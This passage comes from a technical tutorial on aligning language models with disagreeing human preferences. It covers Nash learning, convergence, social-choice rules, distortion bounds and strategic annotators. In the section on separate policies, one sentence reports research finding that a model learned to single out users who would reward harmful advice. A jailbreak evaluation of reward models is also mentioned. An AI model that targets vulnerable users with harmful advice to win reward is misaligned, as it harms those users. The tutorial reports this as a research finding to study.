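Suppose all three responses start with equal probability, τ = 0.1 and η = 5. In the first round, B's win rate is 5 points higher than the others', so its probability rises relative to theirs by a factor of exp(5 × 0.05) = 1.28. The probabilities become 30, 39 and 30 per cent. B is now more common, which raises A's win rate because A beats B. After five rounds the probabilities are 35, 40 and 25 per cent, each within a percentage point of the equilibrium.

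Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) follows the same procedure but skips the second step, fitting the policy directly to the preferred and rejected responses in each pair. Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, compares new responses with responses from a blend of the current and reference policies, rather than from the current policy alone.

### Convergence and the duality gap

Without the penalty, the same updates never settle.

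| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 52% | 15% |
| 11 | 70% | 16% | 14% |
| 17 | 19% | 22% | 59% |
| 20 | 9% | 68% | 23% |
| Average of all policies so far | 40% | 33% | 27% |

When B becomes common, A starts winning. Then C starts beating A, and B becomes even more common than before. The average over time is still close to the equilibrium of 44, 33 and 22 per cent.

The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. It is the highest payoff any rival can get against the policy, minus the policy's lowest payoff against any rival. Without a penalty, this is twice the amount by which the best rival's win rate exceeds one half. A policy that always gives B has a gap of 0.2, because A beats it 60 per cent of the time. The gap is 0.07 for the policy in round 20, 0.03 for the average, and zero for the equilibrium.

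Some algorithms guarantee only that the average policy converges. This is awkward for language models because averaging two networks' weights doesn't average their response probabilities. A developer would have to store the model from every round and pick one at random for each response. Cai and colleagues list two self-play methods, SPO and SPPO, among the algorithms with only this average guarantee. They list INPO among the methods whose last policy converges, so a developer can deploy the final model. In the worked example, the penalty made the last policy converge but also changed the target from 44, 33 and 22 per cent to 34, 40 and 26 per cent.

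A developer can't calculate a language model's duality gap exactly, because nobody can search every rival policy. But training a rival against the frozen policy gives a lower bound. If that rival wins 58 per cent of comparisons, the unpenalised gap is at least 0.16.

### What training experiments have found

Convergence proofs usually assume that the win rates are known. In practice the policy has to learn them from the responses it samples, and it may hardly ever sample a good one. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, construct a case in which INPO's gap stays large until it has drawn on the order of exp(1/(4τ)) samples. For τ = 0.0025, a value they use in their experiments, this is exp(100), or about 10⁴³. INPO still works with that penalty, so ordinary training must be much easier than the constructed case.

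Their remedy adds a term that keeps the new policy close to its own recent samples, and a second policy that searches for responses on which the existing comparisons provide the least information about how the main policy should behave. For language models, they use an approximation called DENPO, which needs less computation.

They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct over three iterations of 20,000 prompts each. The baselines were INPO and XPO, which is a version of DPO with added exploration. The table shows win rates on two chat benchmarks judged by language models, averaged over three training runs.

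| Policy | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| XPO | 40.8% | 45.3% |
| INPO, default step size | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| DENPO, default step size | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| INPO, step size 8 times larger | 26.8% | 17.7% |
| DENPO, step size 8 times larger | 47.9% | 55.1% |

At the default step size, the added exploration made no clear difference. DENPO's advantage is that it still works with large steps, which ruin INPO's performance. The large-step runs also used a quarter of the default penalty weight, so the step size wasn't the only change.

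Both Nash methods beat XPO at the default step size, but this isn't evidence that they handle circular preferences better, because the training feedback came from a reward model and so contained no cycles. Liu and colleagues prove that when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, Nash learning and RLHF have the same solution as the penalty goes to zero. The better results must come from how the methods sample and update. A fair test of the game itself would need human comparisons that contain known cycles, and people to judge the trained policies.

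### When the equilibrium mixes responses

Without a penalty, Nash learning preserves diversity only in some cases, although its supporters often describe it as preserving diversity. Liu and colleagues prove that if one response, called a Condorcet winner, beats each of the others by a majority, even one of 51 per cent, the equilibrium gives that response every time. If there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium mixes at least three responses.

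A preference cycle does not guarantee that the equilibrium policy will mix responses. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle, but a fourth response, D, beats each of them 51 per cent of the time. The equilibrium policy then always chooses D.

Liu and colleagues also prove that Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses grows. The proof uses the random-ranking model, so it has the same weakness as their result on cycles. In that model's underlying population, the response with the largest weight beats all the others, so the equilibrium of the population's preferences gives only that response.

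When there is no Condorcet winner, the natural generalisation is the Smith set, the smallest set of responses whose members all beat everything outside it. If D loses to A, B and C, the Smith set is A, B and C. A method is Smith consistent if it never gives a response outside this set. Nash learning without a penalty meets this condition, although it doesn't always use the whole set. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in a single cycle, where the equilibrium gives three of them a third of the time each and never gives the fourth.

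In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) find exact conditions under which other payoffs have these properties. They replace the preference probability p with a function Ψ(p) and assume that Ψ is continuous at one half.

- The equilibrium always picks a Condorcet winner if and only if Ψ(p) is below Ψ(½) for every p below one half, and at least Ψ(½) for every p above it.
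- It also mixes whenever there is no winner if and only if, in addition, Ψ(p) + Ψ(1 − p) is never less than 2Ψ(½).
- It is Smith consistent if and only if, in addition, that sum always equals 2Ψ(½), which makes the game equivalent to one in which the two players are interchangeable.

Four simple payoffs illustrate the conditions.

| Payoff | Always picks a Condorcet winner | Always mixes if there is none | Smith consistent |
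|---|---|---|---|
| p | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| log(p/(1 − p)) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| p² | Yes | Yes | No |
| √p | Yes | No | No |

These conditions matter in practice because a learned preference model is never exact. The equilibrium still picks a Condorcet winner despite errors in the percentages if the model gets every majority right and gives exactly one half when it compares a response with itself. Smith consistency is more fragile because it requires the probabilities for the two orders of a pair to add up to 1, and Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't guarantee this. A developer can restore the condition by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results, which doubles the computation.

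### Why no payoff reproduces the population's shares

If 73 per cent of people prefer A and 27 per cent prefer B, a developer may want the system to give A 73 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues call this preference matching. The unpenalised game does not achieve it, because its solution gives A every time. For more than two responses, they use the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each response a score, and make each response's target probability proportional to exp(score).

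They prove that no smooth change to the payoff can fix this by making the target policy the only equilibrium for every possible target. The proof assumes that the payoff for comparing two different responses depends only on the ratio of their target probabilities, because under the Bradley–Terry model a comparison reveals only that ratio. It also assumes that the payoff for comparing a response with itself is constant, and that neither payoff depends on the number of possible responses.

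The proof starts from the fact that if the only equilibrium uses every response, it must earn the same payoff against each of them. The same payoff rule must work for every target, so this equality must still hold when a little probability moves from one response to another in the target. This restricts the payoff function so much that no function meets all the conditions.

The result has an exception, because a suitable game exists if payoffs may depend on the number of responses, n. The payoff for response i is n − 1 against itself and, against a different response j, minus the ratio of j's target probability to i's. In the 73 to 27 case, the payoff is 1 for matching responses, −0.37 for A against B and −2.70 for B against A. Giving A 73 per cent of the time then has an expected payoff of exactly zero against either response. But a language model has far too many possible responses for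 anyone to set these payoffs in practice.

The theorem also covers only games without a penalty. With a penalty, the equilibrium matches the target exactly if the payoff is the log-odds, the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, τ = 1, and the reference policy gives every response equal probability. RLHF also matches the target exactly with those settings. Real reference policies are far from uniform, so this is not a practical solution either.

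### Is the worst-case opponent too pessimistic?

Koriyama and Liang object that Nash learning trains a policy to do well against an adversary, which makes it more pessimistic than RLHF. They suggest this may be the wrong aim for a generative model. A user normally sees only one response.

The example shows the drawback. If the model before training gives A, B and C equally often, a policy that always gives B beats it 53.3 per cent of the time. The equilibrium policy beats the original model exactly 50 per cent of the time, so by this measure training to the equilibrium has not improved the model.

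This comparison exaggerates the equilibrium's disadvantage, because real models also give many poor responses. If we add a response D that loses to each of the others 90 per cent of the time, and the original model gives all four equally often, the equilibrium never gives D. It now beats the original model 60 per cent of the time, against 62.5 per cent for always giving B. That is 2.5 points lower, but no other policy can beat the equilibrium more than half the time, whereas A still beats B 60 per cent of the time. And if a score explains people's preferences well, Koriyama and Liang's own theorem implies that Nash learning has little disadvantage, since its policy is close to RLHF's.

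The value of this protection depends on whether anyone will compare the system with its competitors. A company whose users try competing models side by side has a reason to want it. A hospital choosing how its system should explain a diagnosis has less reason, and may care more about the average benefit to patients who want different things, which a win rate doesn't measure.

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, make the opposite complaint, that Nash learning isn't cautious enough. Suppose one response wins half the time against everything the opponent gives, while another wins 90 per cent of the time against half of the opponent's responses and 10 per cent against the rest. Both win 50 per cent of the time on average, so they count as equally good in the game. The researchers replace the average with a measure of risk that gives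 more weight to bad results. They report better safety results with no statistically significant drop in win rate.

The two complaints are compatible. Nash learning optimizes against the worst-case rival policy but still averages over prompts, people and responses. A policy that no rival beats on average can therefore still fail badly for a small group of users.

### Leader–follower and multiplayer games

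In the standard game, both players choose their policies at once. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits first and a follower then chooses. If the follower sees only the leader's policy, the order makes no difference here, because one player's gain is the other's loss and von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. The order does matter if the follower sees the leader's actual response. In the example, the best reply to A wins 65 per cent of the time, the best reply to B 60 per cent and the best reply to C 70 per cent. The leader should therefore give B, and the follower should replace it with A.

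This resembles a system that writes a draft and then revises it. But C beats A, so a second revision would change the answer again. Koriyama and Liang's alternative to Nash learning makes each revision at random and keeps revising until the share of each response stops changing. Given a response x, it picks the next response y with probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(U(x, y)), where U increases as more people prefer y to x. If U is the log-odds of that preference and the reference policy is uniform, a system that has just given B moves to A 51 per cent of the time, stays with B 34 per cent and moves to C 15 per cent.

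The shares settle at 32 per cent for A, 37 for B and 30 for C. Nash learning with the same log-odds and τ = 1 gives 32, 38 and 30 per cent, and RLHF on the Bradley–Terry scores gives 31, 38 and 31. With a penalty this strong, the three methods give almost the same shares, even though the preferences are circular.

Horwitz and colleagues instead use a leader to update the policy and a follower to track the bias in risk estimates from small samples.

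Multiplayer versions come in two kinds. In one, a policy trains against several opponents, such as its own earlier versions or different models. Nan and colleagues describe one such method, called MNPO. In the other, each player represents a party with its own utility. The parties' gains don't have to cancel out, so the guarantee of winning at least half the time no longer holds. There may also be several equilibria, just as two people passing in a corridor can both keep left or both keep right.

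## Pooling the judgements of people who disagree

When people disagree, a reward fitted to all their comparisons has to favour some judgements over others. The fitting method determines which ones, so it is a voting rule, even if the developer didn't intend it as one. Researchers can use social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions, to identify the rule and its flaws.

### Borda scores and maximal lotteries

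Under the Borda count, each voter ranks the options and gives each one a point for every option below it. In the Nash learning example, the majorities among the 100 people form a cycle. A earns 60 points from the people who rank it above B and 35 from those who rank it above C, for a total of 95. C also earns 95 and B earns 110, so B comes first, as it did in the Bradley–Terry fit.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted scores always rank responses by Borda score, as long as the developer compares every pair equally often and the scores can take any values.

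1. At the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each response equals the number it actually had.
2. The predicted number rises with the response's score, so a response with more wins must have a higher score.

Without a KL penalty, RLHF always gives the response with the highest Borda score, and DPO has the same solution. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, warns that real annotation often breaks the conditions for this result. Developers may compare long or controversial responses more often than others, and different groups of annotators may judge different pairs.

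Nash learning without a penalty corresponds to another voting rule, called maximal lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over options, and the maximal lottery is the equilibrium described earlier. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends the rule for language models, partly because it can spread probability over several options.

With only two options, however, even a narrow majority determines the response every time. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise this objection against both RLHF and Nash learning in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. A KL penalty softens the effect. Suppose people split 51 to 49 and the reference policy gives both responses equally often. With a penalty weight of τ = 0.1, RLHF gives the more popular response 60 per cent of the time and Nash learning 52 per cent. At τ = 0.001, both give it more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

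### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's judgements but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. In their hypothetical case, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps most users slightly but badly harms the students who need the grant.

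If hidden context only adds independent noise with the same distribution to the value of every response, the fitted scores still rank responses by average utility, under mild conditions on the noise. In the Pell Grant example, the noise doesn't have the same distribution for every response, because income matters much more for the Pell Grant response than for the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, even with unlimited data.

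Their proposal, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In one version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s marks a response that people judge inconsistently. For a whole dataset, the developer can compute r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. The remainder comes from hidden context.

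The team tested this on Anthropic data in which annotators had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 with helpfulness data alone and 0.77 with harmlessness data alone. It fell to 0.53 when the team combined the two without labelling which was which, so the method detected the conflict.

The distributions also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 per cent of these prompts. A distributional model that ranked answers by the bottom 1 per cent of their distributions did so for 13 per cent, and was only 2 points less accurate on helpfulness. Ranking by the low end suits safety, where one serious objection should count for a lot, but on matters of taste it would probably favour bland answers that nobody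 dislikes.

### How sharper choices hide the strength of preferences

Suppose 60 per cent of people value response X at 0.6 and Y at 0.5, while the other 40 per cent value X at 0 and Y at 1. X's average utility is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and Y's is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70. Y is much better on average, but when people compare the two, they will pick Y more often than X only if their choices are noisy enough.

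| Choice sharpness (β) | Larger group picks X | Smaller group picks X | X's overall share | Response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 1% | 38% | Y |
| 16 | 83% | 0% | 50% | Close to a tie |
| 50 | 99% | 0% | 60% | X |

At β = 5, members of the larger group care so little that they often pick Y, while members of the smaller group almost never pick X. This difference in consistency shows how much more strongly the smaller group cares. At β = 50, both groups are almost perfectly consistent, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one and the larger group's choice wins. Nash learning doesn't help, because with two responses it also follows the majority.

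Developers usually want consistent annotators, and some discard judgements that disagree with the rest. In this example, discarding them would remove the evidence that one group cares more.

*MixDPO* (2026) tries to model the strength of preferences by letting sensitivity (β) vary instead of fixing one value for everybody. It reports that this preserves subgroups' preferences better, with competitive overall results. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of each choice depends only on β times the difference in value, so a careful person with mild preferences can produce the same data as a careless person with strong ones.

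### Distortion

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a method can lose in this way. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers, so a distortion of 1 is perfect. Choosing X in the example gives a ratio of 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9.

If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

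(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 25 at β = 50. To see why, suppose β = 5 and there are a large number of responses. About 2.5 per cent of people value one special response at 1 and the rest at 0. Everybody else values the special response at 0 and the rest at 0.01. With these numbers, every response wins half its comparisons against every other, so nobody can tell from the data which response is special. Yet its average utility is 0.0247, while the others average 0.0098, a ratio of 2.53.

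Nash learning achieves exactly this limit. The proof bounds the logistic curve between straight lines, which are easy to average over people.

1. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility.
2. At β = 5, the probability that a person prefers a response worth u to one worth v is at most ½ + 5 × (0.25u − 0.099v). The 0.25 is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and 0.099 is its average slope between 0 and 5.
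3. Averaged over people and responses, the bracket must be at least zero, or the equilibrium policy would win less than half the time. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most 0.25/0.099 ≈ 2.53 times the equilibrium policy's.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the guarantee still holds with a KL penalty if the policy is compared only with policies at least as close to the reference.

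RLHF and DPO do worse. Without a KL constraint, which restricts how far the policy can move from the reference, their distortion is at most the limit squared, or 6.4 at β = 5, and at least about β for large β. With the constraint, it can grow exponentially with β.

For example, suppose β = 10. Of every 1,000 people, 999 value A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, while one person values B at 1 and A and C at 0. Nearly everyone picks C over A or B, but the one person who prefers B gives it a slightly better record against C than A has. If C appears in the data several thousand times as often as A or B, comparisons with C dominate the fit. B then gets a higher score than A, even though 73 per cent of people choose A over B when they compare them directly.

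Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often and almost never gives C. The constraint stops the trained policy from giving C much more often, so it can only choose between A and B. It picks B, which has an average utility of 0.001, even though A has an average utility of 0.1. If the developer selects the two responses in a pair together, rather than drawing each independently, distortion can be unlimited at any β.

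The exponential result depends on a large mismatch between the responses being compared and those the reference policy gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the two match. This is another reason to follow Lambert's advice and collect comparisons using responses from the developer's own model.

The theorems also assume that everybody has the same β, that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons for each prompt. Distortion is a ratio, so it can be high even when little is at stake. In the example behind the lower limit, the loss is only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Worst-case results also do not show how close real populations come to the worst case, or whether Nash learning delivers more average utility than RLHF on ordinary data.

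### Arrow's theorem and axioms for alignment

Another way to judge a voting rule is to list the properties it should have, called axioms, and check which ones it satisfies. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can satisfy some reasonable lists. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) sets out his conditions. The rule must turn any set of individual rankings into a complete group ranking without cycles. If everybody prefers A to B, so must the group. The group's ranking of A against B must depend only on how individuals rank A against B (independence of irrelevant alternatives). With three or more options, the only rules that meet all these conditions copy one fixed person's ranking.

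The Borda count violates independence. Suppose 60 people prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so A wins. Now add C, which the 60 rank last and the 40 rank between B and A. With two points for each first place and one for each second, A gets 120 points and B gets 60 + 80 = 140, so B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Developers create the same effect when they choose which responses to compare. Stanford notes that Borda satisfies a weaker version of independence, which lets the result for A and B also depend on how many options each person ranks between them. Counting those options is sometimes an advantage, because their number is a rough sign of how much a person cares.

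Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, examine two axioms for reward models. Pareto optimality requires the reward to rank response A above response B if everyone does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to match the majority's preference on every pair of responses if some available reward can. They assume the reward is linear, meaning it is a weighted sum of a response's features. Fitting such a reward with the Bradley–Terry model can violate both axioms.

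A fitted model can contradict a unanimous group, as in this small case adapted from their proof. Four responses have two features each.

| Response | Features | Value to 60% of people (weights 1 and 4) | Value to 40% (weights −1 and 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 6 | −2 |
| B | 1, 1 | 5 | −1 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01, 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Everybody prefers D to C. If people always choose what they value more and the developer compares all pairs equally often, the best-fitting weights are about 0.2 and 0.1. These weights score C at 0 and D slightly below 0, so the reward ranks C above D. The fit has only two weights to adjust, and it uses them to match the disputes over A and B.

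A reward model that can give any response any score avoids this failure. It ranks responses by the Borda count, which respects unanimity but can still contradict majorities. Real reward models lie between the two cases, because training changes the features as well as their weights.

Ge and colleagues' rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, satisfies both axioms. It counts how many others each response beats in a majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it picks the response with the highest count that a linear reward could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm that learns a linear reward and violates the two axioms less often than Bradley–Terry on synthetic and real data. Making this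 algorithm efficient for large numbers of responses remains an open problem.

Maximal lotteries fail a different axiom, monotonicity, which requires that a response never becomes less likely because somebody ranks it higher. In the earlier example with 100 people, the equilibrium gives A 44.4 per cent of the time, and five people rank the responses C, B, A. If two of these five move A above B, A's share falls to 42.6 per cent. This happens because A now beats B by a larger majority, which makes B, the response that beats C, a weaker choice and so raises C's share.

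### Giving each group its share

Neither Borda nor maximal lotteries guarantees a minority any share of the responses. The simplest rule that does is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite. Pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to carry it out. Every pair splits evenly if half of people rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, but also if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. The data are identical, but A is the favourite of half the people in the first population and of nobody in the second.

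Kim and colleagues use the comparison data to set an upper limit on the share of people who favour each option. People whose favourite is A prefer it in every comparison, so their share of the population can't exceed A's lowest win rate. Among the 100 people, these limits are 35 per cent for A, 40 for B and 30 for C, close to the true shares of 35, 35 and 30. Their algorithm finds all the population shares that fit the comparisons and builds a policy that chooses each group's favourite with a probability of at least some fraction of that group's share. The policy also limits what a group can gain by misreporting. A further setting lets the developer give up some proportionality to make the policy more likely to choose the Condorcet winner.

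| Rule | Respects unanimity | Picks a Condorcet winner | Gives every group's favourite a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Yes | No | No |
| Bradley–Terry with a linear reward | No | No | No |
| Ge and colleagues' rule | Yes | If a linear reward can rank it first | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random dictatorship | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues' rule | Yes | Only if adjusted towards it | Yes |

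All these rules give everybody the same policy. A system with user accounts can do better if it knows something about who is asking. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that the developer names in advance. If the groups don't overlap, the developer can solve one game for each. But the same person can be a teacher, a parent and a Spanish speaker, and ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations.

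Their algorithm keeps one policy for each group. When a user arrives, it combines the policies of that user's groups, asks the user for one comparison, and updates those policies. With enough comparisons, every group gets the same distortion limit that Nash learning guarantees for the whole population, measured against the best single policy for that group. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to a group's size, so the guarantee requires the most data for small groups.

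In a test with human ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The evidence is encouraging but modest, because the team simulated the comparisons from the ratings and coffee has little in common with a request for advice. Brodkey and colleagues also prove that the limit for the whole population can't be improved if the groups reveal nothing about what their members want, so the method can't help in that case.

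### Averages, shares, the worst-off and separate policies

The X and Y example shows how much the choice of aim matters. The values below assume that the developer knows everyone's utilities.

| Aim | How often the system gives X | Larger group's utility | Smaller group's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 100% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Highest average | 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
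| Proportional shares | 60% | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 45% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Separate policies | Always to the larger group, never to the smaller | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

Averaging makes most sense when people want the same thing and disagree only because they make mistakes, as when they judge whether an explanation is clear. It is also a reasonable aim when people want different things, but then the developer needs to know how much each person cares, which comparisons alone may not show.

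Proportional shares suit contested questions that have no right answer, when one system will shape what many people read. A system that always gave the view held by 51 per cent would never show readers the other view. But proportional shares suit questions of fact poorly. If 10 per cent of annotators prefer an answer with the wrong dose of a medicine, the system should not give that answer 10 per cent of the time. Proportional shares also ignore how strongly people hold their preferences, which is why they give a low average in the table.

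The case for protecting the worst-off group is strongest when a bad response does serious harm, as in the Pell Grant example. Gölz and colleagues describe methods that sort users into clusters, learn a reward for each and maximise the lowest reward. This aim is harder to justify when little is at stake, as in the table, where it raises the larger group's utility from 0.50 to 0.55 by cutting the smaller group's from 1.00 to 0.55. It also requires comparing utilities across groups, but a cluster's fitted scores have no natural zero.

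Separate policies are best for matters of taste, such as tone or length, where one person's answer doesn't affect anyone else. They are less suitable when people care what others receive, for example when they don't want strangers to see instructions for making a bomb. Stanford's chapter calls such preferences nosy. Williams and colleagues found that a model learned to identify the few users who would reward harmful advice, and personalisation brings back that danger.

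A developer who doesn't know who the user is can still get some of the benefit of separate policies by offering a choice of responses. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, have a policy give k responses and let the user pick. They show how to train the policy so that the user prefers at least one of the k responses to a single response from any rival policy with probability k/(k + 1) or more. That is two-thirds for two responses and three-quarters for three, and no method can guarantee more. Sampling repeatedly from a Nash policy doesn't achieve this, because a policy that always follows the majority gives the same response every time. In the example, showing both X and Y would give everybody their favourite, but they would have to read two answers.

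Another option is to find responses that opponents agree on. Community Notes, the system that adds context to posts on X (formerly Twitter), estimates how much of a note's approval comes from raters who share its political slant, and publishes notes that still score well after that share is removed. Because this method rewards common ground, it works best on questions where opponents already have some.

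### What a practitioner can inspect

These checks all require the developer to record who made each judgement and to have several people judge the same pairs. Filters like NVIDIA's remove much of the disagreement, so the developer should analyse it before filtering. If people disagree as much within groups as between them, the cause is more likely to be noise or unclear instructions than a difference in values. If each group agrees internally but not with the others, a single reward will favour some groups' judgements over others'.

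Win rates by group show which group's preferences the system favours. In the X and Y example at β = 50, an overall win rate of 60 per cent for X hides rates of 99 per cent in one group and zero in the other. Win rates for small groups are informative only if those groups have enough comparisons. A win rate near one half has a standard error of about 11 percentage points with 20 comparisons and 3.5 with 200.

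Overall agreement can mislead in the same way when the aim is to reflect a range of opinion. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a model can match the overall distribution of answers while misrepresenting particular groups. For example, suppose 90 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of an equally large group would say yes to a question. A model that says yes half the time on behalf of each group would match the overall rate but be wrong by 40 percentage points for both groups.

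Some properties can't be checked with comparisons at all. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), which studies how to choose k models to represent a population of users, shows that one standard form of proportional representation can't be confirmed even with complete data on users' choices among every set of k models. Win rates also don't measure how much people care, so a developer who wants to maximise average utility should ask annotators to rate responses as well as compare them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to accurate ratings recovers average utility, though real people use rating scales differently.

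Finally, the developer should compare the annotators with the people who will use the system. Suppose the users split 60 to 40, as before, but 85 per cent of the annotators come from the larger group. X then wins 53 per cent of comparisons even at β = 5, so the developer chooses X, although its average utility is half that of Y. Reweighting the comparisons to match the users would make Y win again.

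Matching the users' proportions may still not give the highest average utility. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines how total welfare changes when one source of training data gets slightly more weight. At the RLHF solution, these changes average to zero across sources, but the best weighting requires each to be zero. A developer who can measure users' welfare directly could therefore sometimes raise it by giving certain annotators more than proportional weight.

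## When the people giving feedback answer strategically

Rules for pooling judgements usually rely on the assumption that people report what they actually prefer. But a person who knows that their answers shape a shared model, and cares how it behaves, may get a model closer to what they want by exaggerating.

Suppose three people set the tone of a shared assistant on a scale from 0, very formal, to 1, very casual. They want 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and each is happier the closer the setting is to their own ideal. If the system takes the mean of their reports, honest reports give 0.5. The third person can report 1 instead, which raises the mean to about 0.57. The first person can respond by reporting 0, which brings the mean back to 0.5, but now two of the three reports are false and the developer no longer knows what those two people want.

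If the system takes the median, the third person gains nothing by exaggerating. Any report above 0.5 leaves the median at 0.5, and any report below 0.5 moves it further from 0.8. The same holds for the first person in the other direction, and the second already has the setting they want. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

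The median achieves this by ignoring how far each person is from it. If two people want 0.2 and one wants 0.8, the median is 0.2 and the mean is 0.4. The median is the better choice if the harm to each person is proportional to their distance from the setting. If harm grows with the square of the distance, total harm in this example is 50 per cent higher at the median than at the mean.

The methods described so far are not strategyproof. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with pointing out that annotators can gain by misreporting when the fitted reward follows the Borda count. In the 100-person example, B wins with 110 points, while A and C have 95 each. B is the last choice of the 25 people who rank the responses C, A, B. If 16 of them pretend to prefer A to C, A's total rises to 111 and A wins.

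People can also manipulate Nash learning by exploiting its failure of monotonicity. When the two people who rank the responses C, B, A move A above B, the share of their favourite, C, rises from 22.2 to 25.5 per cent, and the shares of both other responses fall.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its exceptions

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem is almost unavoidable. Their result covers rules that pick one winner from people's rankings, accept every possible ranking, and let at least three options win. Any such rule that is strategyproof is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins. Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use chance. A strategyproof rule of this kind must be a random mixture of dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed options.

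A designer can escape the theorem by relaxing one of its conditions.

- With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof.
- If preferences are single-peaked, the median works. This means that the options lie on a line, and each person has one ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The tone example fits this description.
- If a decision consists of separate issues, and nobody's view on one depends on the result of another, people can vote on each issue separately. Stanford's chapter warns that the combined result can be one that everybody would trade for another. It also doubts that the condition holds for language models, since a very helpful response may unavoidably carry some risk of harm.
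- If chance is acceptable, random dictatorship is strategyproof. A person's report matters only when the rule draws that person, and then they want it to show their true favourite.
- If the designer can charge or pay people, payments can cancel the gain from lying.

### How one annotator can steer the result

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) applies these ideas to RLHF. It assumes k annotators, each with a reward that is a weighted sum of a response's known features. Each annotator judges a fixed set of n pairs of responses, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, using their true weights if they are honest and different weights if they are strategic. Annotators care only about their own true reward from the final policy, while the developer wants to maximize the average reward across annotators.

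Their proof that existing methods can be manipulated uses a small example. Ana cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth. The system can give either a balanced response, with 0.5 detail and 0.5 warmth, or a dry one, with 0.75 detail and no warmth. Ana lies by answering as if she disliked warmth as much as she likes detail.

| | Balanced response | Dry response |
|---|---|---|
| True value to Ana | 0.5 | 0.75 |
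| True value to Ben | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value that Ana's false answers imply | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if Ana lies | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Ana's lie switches the system from the balanced response to the dry one. She gains 0.25 and Ben loses 0.5.

Maximising the reward of the worst-off person doesn't help. Suppose Ben instead gives detail and warmth equal weights of 0.5. The balanced response is then worth 0.5 to each of them, and the dry one is worth 0.375 to Ben. If both report honestly, the system picks the balanced response. If Ana tells the same lie, she appears to get nothing from the balanced response, so the system picks the dry one to raise the lowest reward.

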